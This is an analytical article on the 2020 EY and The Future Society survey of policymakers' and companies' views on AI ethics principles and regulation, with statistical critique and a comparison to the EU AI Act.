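# "Bridging AI's trust gaps": the 2020 survey of policymakers and companies by EY and The Future Society

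## Who ran the survey, whom did it ask, and how?

*Bridging AI's trust gaps* is a report on the ethics and regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), based on a survey of 71 policymakers and 284 companies. The accounting and consulting firm EY produced it with The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, and released it in July 2020. Respondents ranked ethical principles, such as fairness and privacy, for 12 uses of AI, and gave their views on how the technology would be governed. EY concluded that policymakers largely agreed on what mattered, that companies had no clear priorities, and that policymakers distrusted companies' intentions. The reliability of those conclusions depends on who answered and how the researchers turned the answers into numbers.

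### The two organizations

EY is a network of legally separate firms, all members of Ernst & Young Global Limited, that sell auditing, tax and advisory services. It is the third-largest accounting firm in the world, according to Bramwell's *EY Global Revenue Grows to $57 Billion in FY 2026* (2026). EY's part of the research came from EYQ, its in-house think tank, which studies long-term trends for business leaders. In the same months, EYQ also published forecasts such as EY's *Will you define the new normal or watch it unfold?* (2020), on how the COVID-19 pandemic might change work, cities and households.

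The Future Society is much smaller than EY. Curtis, Alanoca and colleagues, who wrote about the survey on the society's behalf, say the organization began in 2014 at Harvard Kennedy School, Harvard's school of public policy. It calls itself independent, and EY's *The Future Society*, a short profile, lists consulting among the society's activities, alongside policy research and seminars. In 2020 it said its mission was to advance the "responsible adoption" of AI. Its emphasis has since moved toward risk. Idealist's *The Future Society*, its current profile on a nonprofit jobs site, mentions aligning AI "through better governance" and catastrophic risks from powerful systems. The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026) describes a meeting the society held in London in December 2025 with the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, and UNESCO, the United Nations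 agency for education, science and culture. Participants discussed international "red lines" for AI and systems for reporting AI incidents.

The research team for the 2020 report included three EYQ staff and four people from The Future Society. Gil Forer, who led EYQ, and Nicolas Miailhe, the society's founder and president, sponsored the report. It does not state who paid for the survey. As an auditor, EY stood to gain if companies began paying for outside checks on their AI.

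### The policy background in 2020

By EY's count, governments, companies, universities and mixed groups had issued more than 100 sets of ethical guidelines for AI since 2016. These were statements of principle, and most were not binding. There were binding laws on personal data, such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, and similar laws passed in Brazil and California. In February 2020 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published a White Paper on its approach to AI. EY took this as a sign that policymakers were moving from principles to rules, and presented the survey as a check on whether companies were ready for the change.

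Policymakers answered in December 2019 and January 2020, before the White Paper and before COVID-19 had become a pandemic. EY dated the survey as a whole only to "late 2019 and early 2020", so some companies may have answered a little later.

In the foreword, written during the pandemic, EY suggested that priorities had already shifted: safety and innovation seemed to be gaining weight, while fairness, privacy and precaution seemed to be losing it. EY left open whether this would last, and thought that the spread of facial recognition and health-tracking apps might instead sharpen concern about privacy. The survey had a single round, so it could not measure any such change. Even so, EY used the findings to comment on the crisis. In *How can building trust in AI accelerate your transformation?*, Falk, Jaggi and Srinivasan (2020), the report's three EYQ researchers, began by asking readers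 whether they would trust an algorithm that scanned them for the virus, although most of the survey answers behind the article were given before that question arose.

### Twelve uses of AI and eleven principles

The researchers built the questionnaire from interviews with experts in industry, policy and academia, and from a review of existing guidelines, including documents from Google, Microsoft, the OECD and the European Commission's expert group. They began with 14 use cases (applications of AI) but dropped delivery drones and employee productivity tracking because too few people in either group had answered questions about them.

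Some of the remaining 12 were consumer products: home voice assistants, automated financial planners, fully autonomous vehicles, and facial recognition for check-ins at airports, hotels and banks. Others use an algorithm to make or shape decisions about people, as in recruiting, medical diagnosis and treatment, personalized pricing, and "social credit and underwriting", where AI uses data on people's behavior to decide on loans or set premiums. The list also included surveillance by law enforcement, the analysis of human emotions, the selection of news and other online content, and "behavioral modification", or personalized nudges to change what people do.

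For each use case respondents chose from the same 11 principles. The table paraphrases the definitions in the report's appendix.

| Principle | Meaning in the survey |
|---|---|
| Fairness and avoiding bias | AI should keep the risk of biased or discriminatory results low, whether or not anyone intends them |
| Privacy and data rights | People should have access to the data they generate, and control over it |
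| Explainability | People have a right to understand how an AI reached a decision, in terms an ordinary person can follow |
| Transparency | Users of AI should disclose that they use it, what it can do and where its limits lie |
| Accountability | Someone answers for harm, through fault-finding, compensation and a right of appeal |
| Safety and security | AI should not endanger life or health, and should have safeguards against hacking and criminal misuse |
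| Precaution | Developers and regulators should anticipate catastrophic or existential risks |
| Human autonomy and agency | People decide whether and how to hand decisions to AI |
| Well-being | AI should respect human rights, serve society and spread its benefits fairly |
| Innovation | Companies should deploy AI quickly, and regulators should not hinder them |
| Data access | Datasets for AI should be open to others |

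Several of these definitions affect how to read the results. The survey treats explainability and transparency as separate principles, although people often use the words to mean much the same thing. A bank meets the transparency principle if it tells customers that an algorithm assessed their loan applications, but it meets the explainability principle only if it can also tell a rejected applicant the reason.

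"Safety and security" combines two concerns that a respondent might rank differently. The questionnaire always showed the label with an explanation in parentheses, "cybersecurity and safeguarding individuals' life/health". Someone who chose it for autonomous vehicles may have been thinking of crashes or of hackers, and the data do not show which. EY acknowledged part of the problem, suggesting that the word "cybersecurity" may have drawn companies toward an issue they already knew.

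Precaution has a different problem, which is that its short gloss and full definition describe different things. The gloss was "moving carefully in poorly understood areas", which most people would take as ordinary prudence. The full definition concerns catastrophic or existential risks, on the grounds that advanced AI could profoundly change human existence. EY did not state whether respondents saw the full definitions or only the glosses. If they saw the full definition, few would have had reason to choose precaution for hotel check-ins, even if they wanted the hotel to be careful. A low score is therefore weak evidence that respondents did not care about caution.

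Innovation also differs from most of the other principles on the list, which name something that AI should do or avoid. It includes a view on regulation, so a company that chose it was partly stating how it wished to be regulated.

### From rankings to scores

Respondents filled in the survey online, and EY and The Future Society relied on them to judge their own knowledge of AI and its ethical risks. Policymakers picked the use cases they knew best and saw questions only on those. As EY worded the rule, company respondents skipped a use case only if they reported little knowledge and their company was not implementing AI for it. A well-informed respondent could therefore answer questions about an application that the company did not use.

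The software showed the use cases and principles in random order, which kept any principle from gaining votes merely by being listed first. For each use case, respondents chose the five most important principles and ranked them.

The researchers gave 5 points to a first choice, 4 to a second, and so on down to 1 for a fifth. A principle outside the five received 0. A principle's importance score is the average of its points across a group. In an invented example, four policymakers answer on algorithmic recruiting. Two rank fairness first, one ranks it third and one leaves it out. The importance score for fairness is (5 + 5 + 3 + 0) / 4 = 3.25. The highest possible score is 5, which requires everyone to rank the principle first.

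Each respondent gave out 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 points per use case. If people chose at random, each of the 11 principles would average about 15 / 11 = 1.36 points, which is a useful baseline for every score in the report. EY stated that it weighted the averages by the number of respondents for each use case. But in the two score tables it published, for facial recognition check-ins and home voice assistants, each group's scores add up to 15 apart from rounding (a calculation from the exhibits), so they can be read as plain averages.

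The scores are relative, so one principle can gain points only if another loses them. Each respondent had to choose five of the 11 principles and give the other six nothing, even if they thought all 11 were essential or cared about only one. A near-zero score therefore means that respondents put other principles first, and does not necessarily mean that they thought the principle unimportant.

An average can also hide disagreement inside a group. If ten people all rank privacy third, it scores 3, but it also scores 3 if six rank it first and four leave it out. EY did not publish the distribution of ranks behind its scores, which matters for any claim that policymakers had reached a consensus.

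### Who answered

The survey included 71 policymakers, but each answered on only some of the use cases, so every result comes from fewer people. An average of 25 policymakers answered on each use case, ranging from 20 for autonomous vehicles and for the curation of online content to 33 for algorithmic recruiting. The average for companies was 92. For the two published score tables, the exact number of policymakers can be calculated, because an average over *n* people must be a whole number of points divided by *n*. The only number that fits the scores for facial recognition check-ins is 22, and the only number that fits those for voice assistants is 28.

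In groups this small, one person's answer can noticeably change a score. If one policymaker out of 20 moves a principle from unranked to first place, its score rises by 0.25. The same change by one company out of 92 adds about 0.05. Chance also has a larger effect in small groups. If 25 people chose entirely at random, a principle's score would fall between about 0.7 and 2.1 in 19 cases out of 20; for 92 people, the range would be about 1.0 to 1.7. These ranges are calculated from the scoring rule and the average sample sizes. Policymakers' scores would therefore look more spread out than companies' even if neither group had any preferences. Chance could explain a gap of a few tenths of a point, but not a gap of one or two points.

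EY gave two reasons for collecting four times as many answers from companies as from policymakers. Most of the use cases belong to particular industries, so a typical company could answer on fewer of them than a typical policymaker could, and EY needed more companies to get enough answers on each. AI policy was also a young field with few specialists to ask. The shortage of specialists is the more convincing reason, because companies answered on nearly as many use cases as policymakers did. The published averages imply about 4.2 use cases per policymaker and 3.9 per company. At that rate, 71 companies would have supplied about 23 answers per use case, only two fewer than the policymakers did.

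EY used "policymaker" as shorthand for legislators, regulators and "other policy experts who influence policymaking", and did not report how many of the 71 policymakers belonged to each category. An academic or think-tank researcher who advises a ministry could qualify. Such a person may understand the debate very well but has no power to write the rules, so the survey is a weaker guide to what legislators and regulators were about to do.

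EY did not explain how it and The Future Society found their respondents, how many people they invited, or how many started the survey without finishing it. The analysis included only complete responses. The Future Society says it draws on a global network of experts and institutional partners. If policymakers were invited through that network, the respondents may have been skewed toward people who already shared the society's interest in AI ethics and knew the guidelines from which the researchers took the 11 principles. EY also did not report the company respondents' job titles, which could matter because a lawyer and an engineer at the same firm might well rank privacy differently.

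Both the report and the July 28 press release announcing it (EY, 2020) give the survey's reach as "71 policymakers and 284 companies across 55 countries". The 55 countries cover both groups combined, and EY published neither a list of them nor the number that had policymakers in the survey. The survey reached well beyond Europe and the United States, but its 355 respondents average between six and seven per country, too few to measure opinion in each one. Even if all 55 countries had supplied a policymaker, at least 39 would have supplied only one, and a use case with 25 policymakers, the average, would have had none from at least 30 countries. EY published no results by country or region, so readers cannot check whether the policymakers' views were shared worldwide or came mainly from a few places, such as the EU, where the debate was furthest along.

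## Which ethical principles did each group put first?

EY published rankings and counts for most of the 12 use cases and full scores for only two, facial recognition check-ins and home voice assistants. In those two, policymakers put one or two principles far ahead of the rest, while companies put privacy first by a small margin and spread their remaining points almost evenly.

### The two use cases with published scores

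For facial recognition check-ins, policymakers gave fairness an importance score of 3.14 and privacy 3.09. Transparency came third, at 1.82. Companies gave privacy 1.88, safety and security 1.62 and transparency 1.54. Fairness came seventh among companies, at 1.34, about the score that random choices would have produced (1.36).

| Principle | Policymakers | Companies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
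| Fairness and avoiding bias | 3.14 | 1.34 | +1.80 |
| Privacy and data rights | 3.09 | 1.88 | +1.21 |
| Transparency | 1.82 | 1.54 | +0.28 |
| Well-being | 1.45 | 1.02 | +0.43 |
| Accountability | 1.41 | 1.35 | +0.06 |
| Safety and security | 1.41 | 1.62 | −0.21 |
| Explainability | 0.73 | 1.02 | −0.29 |
| Innovation | 0.14 | 1.27 | −1.13 |
| Precaution, human autonomy and data access | 0.45 to 0.77 | 1.17 to 1.43 | −0.66 to −0.76 |

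The differences are calculated from the exhibits. Biometric Update's *E&Y sees troubling ethics priority gap between execs and pols*, a trade press article, noted that companies scored six principles higher than policymakers did and suggested that this might reassure people worried about facial recognition. But much of this pattern follows from the scoring rule, under which each group's scores add up to 15. Policymakers gave fairness and privacy 6.23 points, which left an average of 0.97 for each of the other nine principles. Companies gave the same two principles 3.22 points, which left an average of 1.31. Companies would therefore tend to score the other principles higher even if they cared no more about them.

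Innovation is an exception, because its gap of 1.13 is much too large for this to explain. Its score of 0.14 among 22 policymakers amounts to three points in total, so at least 19 of them left it out of their top five (a calculation from the exhibits). Companies gave it 1.27, slightly less than random choices would have given it. The gap in this use case therefore came more from policymakers leaving innovation out than from companies favoring it.

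For home voice assistants, both policymakers and companies put privacy first. It scored 4.04 among policymakers, whose second choice scored 2.57, and 1.91 among companies, whose second choice scored 1.73. The lowest scores were 0.32 among policymakers and 0.81 among companies.

Neither use case is typical of the survey. *Why unbiased AI is essential to building a better working world* (Falk, 2020) lists the ten largest of the survey's 132 gaps between the groups, one for each combination of 12 use cases and 11 principles. Four of the ten concerned fairness, including those for law enforcement surveillance and facial recognition, which ranked fourth and fifth. The privacy gap for voice assistants, 2.13, is larger than the fairness gap for facial recognition, so it must be among the top three if Falk ranked the gaps by difference in score. Both published charts therefore include one of the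 five largest gaps, which makes them useful for seeing where the groups differed most but not for judging how far apart they usually were.

### The pattern across all 12 use cases

EY reported how often each group ranked two of the principles, privacy and "safety and security", in its top three. Companies ranked privacy in their top three in 10 of the 12 use cases, and first in seven. Policymakers ranked it in their top three in 11, but first in only two. Companies also ranked safety and security in their top three in 10 use cases, more than twice as often as policymakers did.

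If the principles were ranked at random, each would reach the top three in about 3.3 of the 12 use cases and come first in about one. The repeated high rankings of privacy and security are therefore better evidence that companies had some preference for them than either published chart alone. However, the 12 rankings are not independent, because the same companies appear in several of them.

In their article accompanying the report, Falk and colleagues named the four principles on which the groups differed most:

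- **Fairness** had the largest gap. In seven of the 12 use cases it was in policymakers' top three but not in companies'.
- **Innovation** came second. Companies rated it higher than policymakers did in all 12 use cases.
- **Data access** came third, with companies giving it more weight.
- **Privacy** came fourth, with policymakers giving it more weight.

For companies, the count for fairness is sensitive to the top-three cutoff. In facial recognition, they scored fairness only 0.20 below transparency, their third choice, so a modest change in the answers could have moved fairness into the top three. The 1.80 difference between the two groups' scores is much stronger evidence that they disagree.

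Falk and colleagues also took companies' greater emphasis on innovation as a sign that companies "may not be fully assessing ethical risks". The scores do not support that inference well. For facial recognition, innovation came eighth of the 11 principles among companies. Policymakers scored it near zero, so companies could rate it higher than policymakers did without putting it ahead of safety or privacy.

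### Who cared more about privacy?

EY's publications appear to contradict each other on privacy. According to the report, companies emphasized privacy, and policymakers also rated it highly "but to a lesser degree". According to the article by Falk and colleagues, however, policymakers treat privacy as a primary concern, while many in industry emphasize access to data.

The two accounts use different measures. The report compares rankings within each group's own list, and companies ranked privacy first more often, in seven use cases against policymakers' two. But when scores are close together, a principle can rank first with a low score. For facial recognition, companies ranked privacy first with a score of 1.88, while policymakers ranked it second, just behind fairness, with 3.09. Policymakers gave privacy more points in both published use cases and ranked it in their top three slightly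 more often overall (11 use cases against 10).

Companies put privacy first more consistently than any other principle, but policymakers probably felt more strongly about it. Confirming this would require the scores for the other ten use cases. The contrast with data access is only relative, since companies scored privacy higher than data access in both published cases.

### How firm are the scores?

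EY published no margins of error, so the figures that follow are estimates calculated from the exhibits and the scoring rule. If people choose at random, the mean is 1.36 points per principle and the mean of the squared points is (25 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 1) / 11 = 5. The variance is 5 − 1.36² ≈ 3.14, and the standard deviation, the typical distance of one answer from the mean, is about 1.77.

Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of respondents gives the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an average. EY did not publish the exact number of companies for each use case, so these calculations use the average, 92.

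| Comparison for facial recognition check-ins | Gap | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policymakers: fairness over privacy | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.1 |
| Policymakers: privacy over transparency | 1.27 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| Companies: privacy over safety and security | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.9 |
| Fairness: policymakers over companies | 1.80 | 0.42 | 4.3 |

Fairness and privacy were effectively tied among policymakers. The 22 policymakers gave out 330 points, of which 69 went to fairness and 68 to privacy. Companies' preference for privacy over safety and security in this use case is also too small to rely on. Researchers usually treat a gap as more than chance only if it is at least about two standard errors.

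The fairness gap between the groups is much less likely to be due to chance. Disagreement within a group makes its average less certain, but the gap would be more than three standard errors even if every respondent had given fairness either 5 or 0, the greatest disagreement possible with these averages. These calculations account only for chance and cannot correct for a skewed sample of policymakers.

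EY also described "widespread agreement" among policymakers, but high average scores are not enough to establish that. For facial recognition, at least 14 of the 22 policymakers must have put fairness in their top five to produce its score, but the other eight could have left it out if 13 people ranked it first and one ranked it second. The evidence for a consensus is stronger for voice assistants, where at least 23 of the 28 policymakers must have put privacy in their top five to produce its score of 4.04.

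A group ranking can completely hide a minority's preferences. *Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations* (2026) gives an example with four items, in which the best single ranking for everyone is the ranking of a group with 90% of the weight and does not reflect the different preferences of the other 10%. The order of the top principles might have looked much the same even if a few policymakers had wanted rapid innovation above all.

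### Why were companies' scores so even?

EY concluded that companies lacked a consensus. That fairly describes the averages, but several different situations could have produced them, and the advice for companies would depend on which one did.

**Companies may have had only weak preferences.** Some respondents may have thought that all 11 principles mattered about equally, or may not have considered the question before. Either would make their rankings nearly arbitrary. For facial recognition, companies' scores are close to what arbitrary rankings would produce. If 92 companies had ranked the principles at random, differences at least as large as the published ones would appear about seven times in 100, compared with less than once in 100 for voice assistants (both are calculations from the exhibits). These results, together with privacy's seven first places, suggest that companies had some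 preferences, but weak ones.

Some respondents answered carelessly. *The effectiveness of warning statements in reducing careless responding* (Brühlmann, Memeti and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that between 3% and almost 50% of participants in online surveys are inattentive. Because the principles appeared in random order, people who clicked without reading would have spread their points evenly and pulled every score toward 1.36. EY relied on self-assessed knowledge, which would not have identified experts who rushed through the survey.

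Careless answers may explain some of the evenness in companies' scores, but they are a poor explanation for the disagreement with policymakers over fairness. If half of the companies had answered at random on facial recognition, the attentive half would have had to score privacy at 2.40 to produce the published 1.88, so carelessness could have hidden a fairly strong preference for privacy. The same calculation gives a fairness score of only 1.32 among the attentive half, still far below policymakers' 3.14. Random answers can pull a high score down toward 1.36 but no lower, and companies' fairness score was already slightly below that.

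**Companies had strong but opposing views.** A bank and a supplier of facial recognition cameras might have firm but opposite priorities, which would cancel out in the average. The statistical paper *Efficient and accurate inference for mixtures of Mallows models with Spearman distance* (2022) includes a survey with almost the same format as EY's, in which 507 people in Italy ranked their five favorite reading genres out of 11. A model fitted to the individual rankings identified three groups, with 33%, 23% and 44% of the respondents. The largest group put novels, classics and essays near the top, and comics, horror and teenage fiction near the bottom. The smallest group, mostly teenagers, had nearly the reverse order.

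Something similar could have happened among EY's companies, but a simple split into two camps would not explain the scores. If the members of each camp all agreed, two camps could choose at most ten principles between them, and at least one principle would score zero. The lowest company score was 1.02 for facial recognition and 0.81 for voice assistants, so there would have to be at least three camps, or a good deal of disagreement within each.

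**EY argued that companies favored privacy and cybersecurity because existing rules such as the GDPR already covered them.** It said companies neglected newer issues such as fairness and explainability. It attributed this to incentives, since companies answer to fewer groups than policymakers do and aim to maximize revenue. Curtis and colleagues, writing for The Future Society, added that companies may treat ethical principles as "legal-compliance checklists".

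A later survey of people who build AI systems offers some support for this. *Trustworthy AI in practice* (Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues, 2024) asked 34 practitioners which of four principles they had come across in their projects. Twenty named privacy, 18 transparency, 17 security and 13 fairness, an order close to that of EY's companies. The two reasons for caring about such principles that drew the most agreement were avoiding legal violations and improving overall quality. However, the sample was small and came through the researchers' own contacts, and coming across an issue at work is different from thinking it important.

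EY's account is weak where it separates regulated issues from emerging ones. Article 5 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) already required organizations to process personal data "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner". Fairness there is broader and vaguer than the survey's principle of avoiding bias, but recital 71, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, addresses discrimination directly. As reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal, it calls on organizations that profile people to prevent discriminatory effects based on characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Companies using the GDPR as a checklist would therefore have found fairness on it. They may have paid less attention to fairness because the duties were harder to define or because regulators enforced them less, but EY did not test either possibility.

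Explainability fits EY's description of an unregulated issue better. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist* that the GDPR gave people no right to an explanation of an automated decision. For facial recognition, companies gave explainability 1.02, tied for their lowest score. Policymakers gave it only 0.73 and also scored human autonomy lower than companies did, although EY said policymakers focused relatively more on "fairness, human autonomy and explainability". The explainability difference is within one standard error, so it does not show that companies cared more about it. EY's claim may rest on results for recruiting or lending, where people have more reason to want an explanation, but readers cannot check this because EY published no ranking of explainability across the 12 use cases.

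Both groups saw the word "cybersecurity" in the label for safety and security, so it could explain a difference between them only if companies reacted to it more strongly. A follow-up survey could test this by giving half of the respondents a label about cybersecurity and the other half a label about protecting life and health.

Each respondent's own rankings, which EY did not publish, would be the most useful evidence for testing the other explanations. If companies were divided into camps, their rankings would form clusters, perhaps by industry. But the Italian survey had more than five times as many respondents as EY's average company sample, so EY's data might show only large and distinct camps. If companies were concentrating on existing law, those subject to the GDPR should have ranked privacy higher than similar companies elsewhere.

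Careless answers would be harder to tell apart from real indifference, because both produce scattered rankings. Completion times would help, as would a record of the order in which each person saw the principles, since someone who is not reading may pick the first five.

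## What did each group expect of regulation, and how far did it trust the other?

Besides ranking principles, respondents predicted who would lead AI governance and how much the rules would differ between countries. They also agreed or disagreed with statements about companies, regulators and regulation. Most policymakers expected public bodies to lead, and events since 2020 have been closer to that forecast than to the one companies chose most often. Policymakers viewed companies less favorably than companies viewed themselves. EY also suggested that policymakers knew less about the technology, but the survey supports this only weakly.

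### Two forecasts

EY told respondents that many people expected a multi-stakeholder framework for AI, in which governments, companies and other groups make rules together, and asked who was most likely to lead it. Among companies, 38% chose the private sector, compared with 6% of policymakers (four of 71). Among policymakers, 66% chose an intergovernmental organization, a body that states set up together, such as the OECD. Another 18% chose government, so 84% expected a public body to lead.

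Falk and colleagues wrote that 38% of companies "continue to believe they will lead any rule-making process". This overstates the result, because those companies expected the private sector to lead a framework in which governments also make rules, and the other 62% gave a different answer. From the order of the figures in the chart, 27% appear to have named government and 19% an intergovernmental organization. If so, more companies expected a public body to lead (46%) than the private sector (38%).

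55% of companies expected most countries to accept a single set of universal principles, while 61% of policymakers expected universal standards that countries would implement in different ways. EY concluded that companies were counting on a fairly uniform outcome, which would make compliance simpler. But about 35% of companies appear to have expected countries to adopt different principles altogether, compared with 18% of policymakers. Companies were therefore more likely than policymakers to expect either extreme.

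Both questions were about what respondents thought was likely, so the answers show that the groups had different expectations, but not that they wanted different things. A company that expected the private sector to lead might still have hoped that governments would step in, and a policymaker who expected an intergovernmental organization to lead might have preferred national law. Policymakers may also have had an advantage in forecasting, since some were predicting decisions that they or their colleagues would help to make.

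### The EU's AI Act

The clearest test so far is the EU's AI Act, a binding law that entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans some uses of AI and attaches special duties to others, which it classes as high-risk. For example, developers of high-risk systems must document how these systems work, and look for and correct harmful bias.

Four of the survey's use cases fall at least partly under these rules. The table combines the European Commission's official summary, *AI Act*, with the legal list of high-risk uses in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*. The exceptions to the bans come from an overview by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *The EU AI Act Prohibited AI Practices* (2024).

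| Use case in the survey | What the Act bans | What it classes as high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic recruiting | No specific ban | Targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates |
| Social credit and underwriting | Social scoring | Credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance |
| Human emotion analysis | Emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons | Other emotion recognition |
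| Law enforcement surveillance | Real-time biometric identification in public places, with exceptions such as preventing an imminent threat | Several police uses, including profiling people during investigations |

The Act regulates some of the other use cases much more lightly. Its high-risk list excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as an airport camera that matches a traveler's face to a stored photograph. That exclusion would cover many facial recognition check-ins, although policymakers in the survey gave fairness and privacy very high scores for this use. The list also does not name home voice assistants or news selection. Other laws, including the GDPR, can still apply to these products.

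The bans in the table have applied since February 2025, but the high-risk duties have not yet begun. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July 2026, delayed the duties for the high-risk uses in the table by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It also delayed those for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws by a year, to 2 August 2028. The EU said technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance harder than it had expected.

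Members of the European Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real". She argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay does not fix this. Although the amendment loosened some rules, it also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

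EY was therefore right about the direction of European law but expected change much sooner. Falk and colleagues warned in July 2020 that the time for companies to adapt voluntarily was "closing quickly" and that stricter governance would arrive "soon". Under the current timetable, the duties for recruiting and credit scoring will start more than seven years after that warning.

### How have the forecasts fared?

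The AI Act is evidence against the forecast that the private sector would lead, because public institutions wrote the law and companies that break it face fines. Companies still have a role. Industry experts sit on the committees of the European standards bodies that are drawing up technical standards to help developers comply. The Commission also runs the AI Pact, through which companies can volunteer to follow the main rules early. EY recommended a similar mixture in 2020, with governments passing laws, industry groups developing standards and companies writing their own codes of conduct.

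The EU doesn't quite fit policymakers' most common answer, an intergovernmental organization, either. National governments created the EU by treaty, but it has a directly elected parliament, and its regulations apply directly in every member state. In making the AI Act, it acted more like a government than like the OECD, which mainly issues recommendations.

Outside the EU, South Korea passed a general AI law in December 2024. UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened an AI treaty for signature in 2024. The treaty binds only the states that ratify it.

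There is still no worldwide framework with a clear leader. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026), the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. It would cover human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and the use of AI for public benefit. The compact is still only a proposal, which Britain plans to pursue when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. In the same announcement, the government asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them help with independent testing of their models, so governments still rely partly on companies' cooperation in this area.

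The 84% of policymakers who expected a public body to lead were closer to the truth than the 38% of companies who named the private sector. Among those policymakers, the minority who chose government have so far been at least as accurate as the majority who chose an intergovernmental organization. No answer is right for the whole world, because the question assumed a single framework that does not exist. EY set no deadline for the forecast, so a later agreement could still make the majority's answer more accurate.

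The forecasts about variation are harder to judge, because the answers depended on what respondents meant by "principles" and "standards". If a non-binding text is enough, UNESCO's recommendation roughly fulfils companies' forecast of universal principles that most countries accept. But countries have applied such principles very differently, as most policymakers expected. That makes policymakers' forecast the better one on compliance, which was why EY was interested in the question. For binding rules, the most accurate answer was that countries and regions would each take their own approach, which only a minority in each group chose. Even in the EU, where one law applies everywhere, member states set their own penalty rules within the Act's limits.

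### Did policymakers distrust companies?

EY published responses to seven statements. The table shortens some of them and leaves out neutral answers.

| Statement | Companies: agree / disagree | Policymakers: agree / disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation by industry is better than government regulation of AI | 59% / 16% | 24% / 63% |
| Companies invest in ethical AI even if it reduces profits | 59% / 17% | 21% / 49% |
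| Companies use AI to benefit consumers and society | 72% / 10% | 44% / 34% |
| Regulators understand the complexities of AI technologies and business challenges | 69% / 10% | 11% / 66% |
| Mandating explainability is impossible, since even developers don't always understand how AI works | 54% / 17% | 23% / 66% |
| Mandating explainability is impossible, since AI is very hard to explain to the average person | 57% / 16% | 13% / 79% |
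| Regulating AI is impossible, since algorithms constantly evolve | 49% / 20% | 8% / 79% |

These results are statistically more reliable than the importance scores. The policymakers' percentages all correspond to whole numbers of people out of 71, which suggests that all 71 answered. With samples of 71 and 284, chance would rarely move a percentage by more than about 12 points for policymakers or 6 for companies (calculations from the exhibits). But the shares of each group that agreed differ by at least 28 points on every statement.

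EY concluded from the first three statements that policymakers "don't trust the intentions of companies". The statement about profits supports this best, since policymakers who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by more than two to one. Even a policymaker who disagreed with it, though, could have thought that most companies meant well but that competition would stop them from spending money on ethics.

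Policymakers' preference for government regulation is weaker evidence of distrust. People can trust most companies and still want laws to restrain the few that behave badly, or believe that elected bodies should set the rules whatever companies intend. Policymakers were split on whether companies use AI to benefit society, with slightly more agreeing than disagreeing. Companies were clearly more positive.

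The survey provides less evidence on whether companies trusted policymakers. None of the published statements was about policymakers' intentions, and only one, that regulators understand AI and business, was about their competence. Companies agreed with it by 69% to 10%, while policymakers disagreed by 66% to 11%. Taken at face value, these answers show that companies had far more confidence in regulators' knowledge than policymakers did.

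The wording of this statement is uncertain. The chart gives it as "Regulators understand", but the body of EY's report has "regulators don't understand", in quotation marks, and says that two-thirds of policymakers indicated it. The two passages are consistent if EY was paraphrasing. But if respondents saw the negative version and the chart left out "don't", most companies were criticizing regulators and most policymakers were defending them. That would reverse EY's conclusion and fit the other answers better. The questionnaire would show which wording respondents saw, but EY did not publish it.

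### Did policymakers know less about the technology?

EY suggested that policymakers understood the ethical "big picture" but might be less familiar than companies with technical and business details. Its evidence was that most policymakers doubted regulators' understanding and rejected the three statements about what the law could not do.

Those three statements are poor tests of knowledge because each joins a fact to a conclusion. A policymaker could accept that developers do not always understand their own systems and still think a law could require explanations. The law could ban the use of systems that no one can explain in hiring, or require companies to give only the main reasons for a decision. So someone who disagreed with the statement might have known the technology very well. A company that agreed with it may have done so because it wanted to avoid the rule.

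The European Commission has since taken this position. In its summary of the AI Act, it gives as a reason for the rules that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision. Article 86 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI. The explanation must cover the role of the system and the main elements of the decision, but not everything that happened inside the model. The requirement is therefore more modest than companies may have imagined when they called it impossible.

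The right in Article 86 may have limited practical effect, according to a commentary from the research program AlgoSoc, partly because it covers only high-risk systems and the GDPR already contains an equivalent right. Wachter and colleagues had disputed that the GDPR contains such a right, so the value of Article 86 depends partly on how one reads the GDPR.

The statement about constantly evolving algorithms has the same flaw. Lawmakers can regulate a use, such as screening job applicants, without specifying which algorithm a company may choose. The AI Act largely does this in its list of high-risk uses. Lawmakers may have to update such a law as technology changes, which gives companies' concern some support, but they can still make one. The EU's 2026 amendment, for example, added the ban on sexual images partly in response to new technology, less than two years after the Act entered into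 force.

Another problem with using the statement about regulators as evidence of policymakers' knowledge is that EY's policymakers included policy experts who were not regulators. When these experts said that regulators did not understand AI, they were judging other people's knowledge. The statement also covered both technology and business challenges, so a respondent might have thought regulators competent in one and weak in the other.

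EY cautioned that policymakers' technical skills were not "a major focus of the survey" and that its conclusions about them rested on three questions, although its chart shows four. It defended those conclusions as "directionally consistent" and based on self-reported data. But it assumed companies' expertise, writing that they "presumably" knew more about business and technical matters, and it published no test of either group's knowledge.

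### Were companies inclined to agree with everything?

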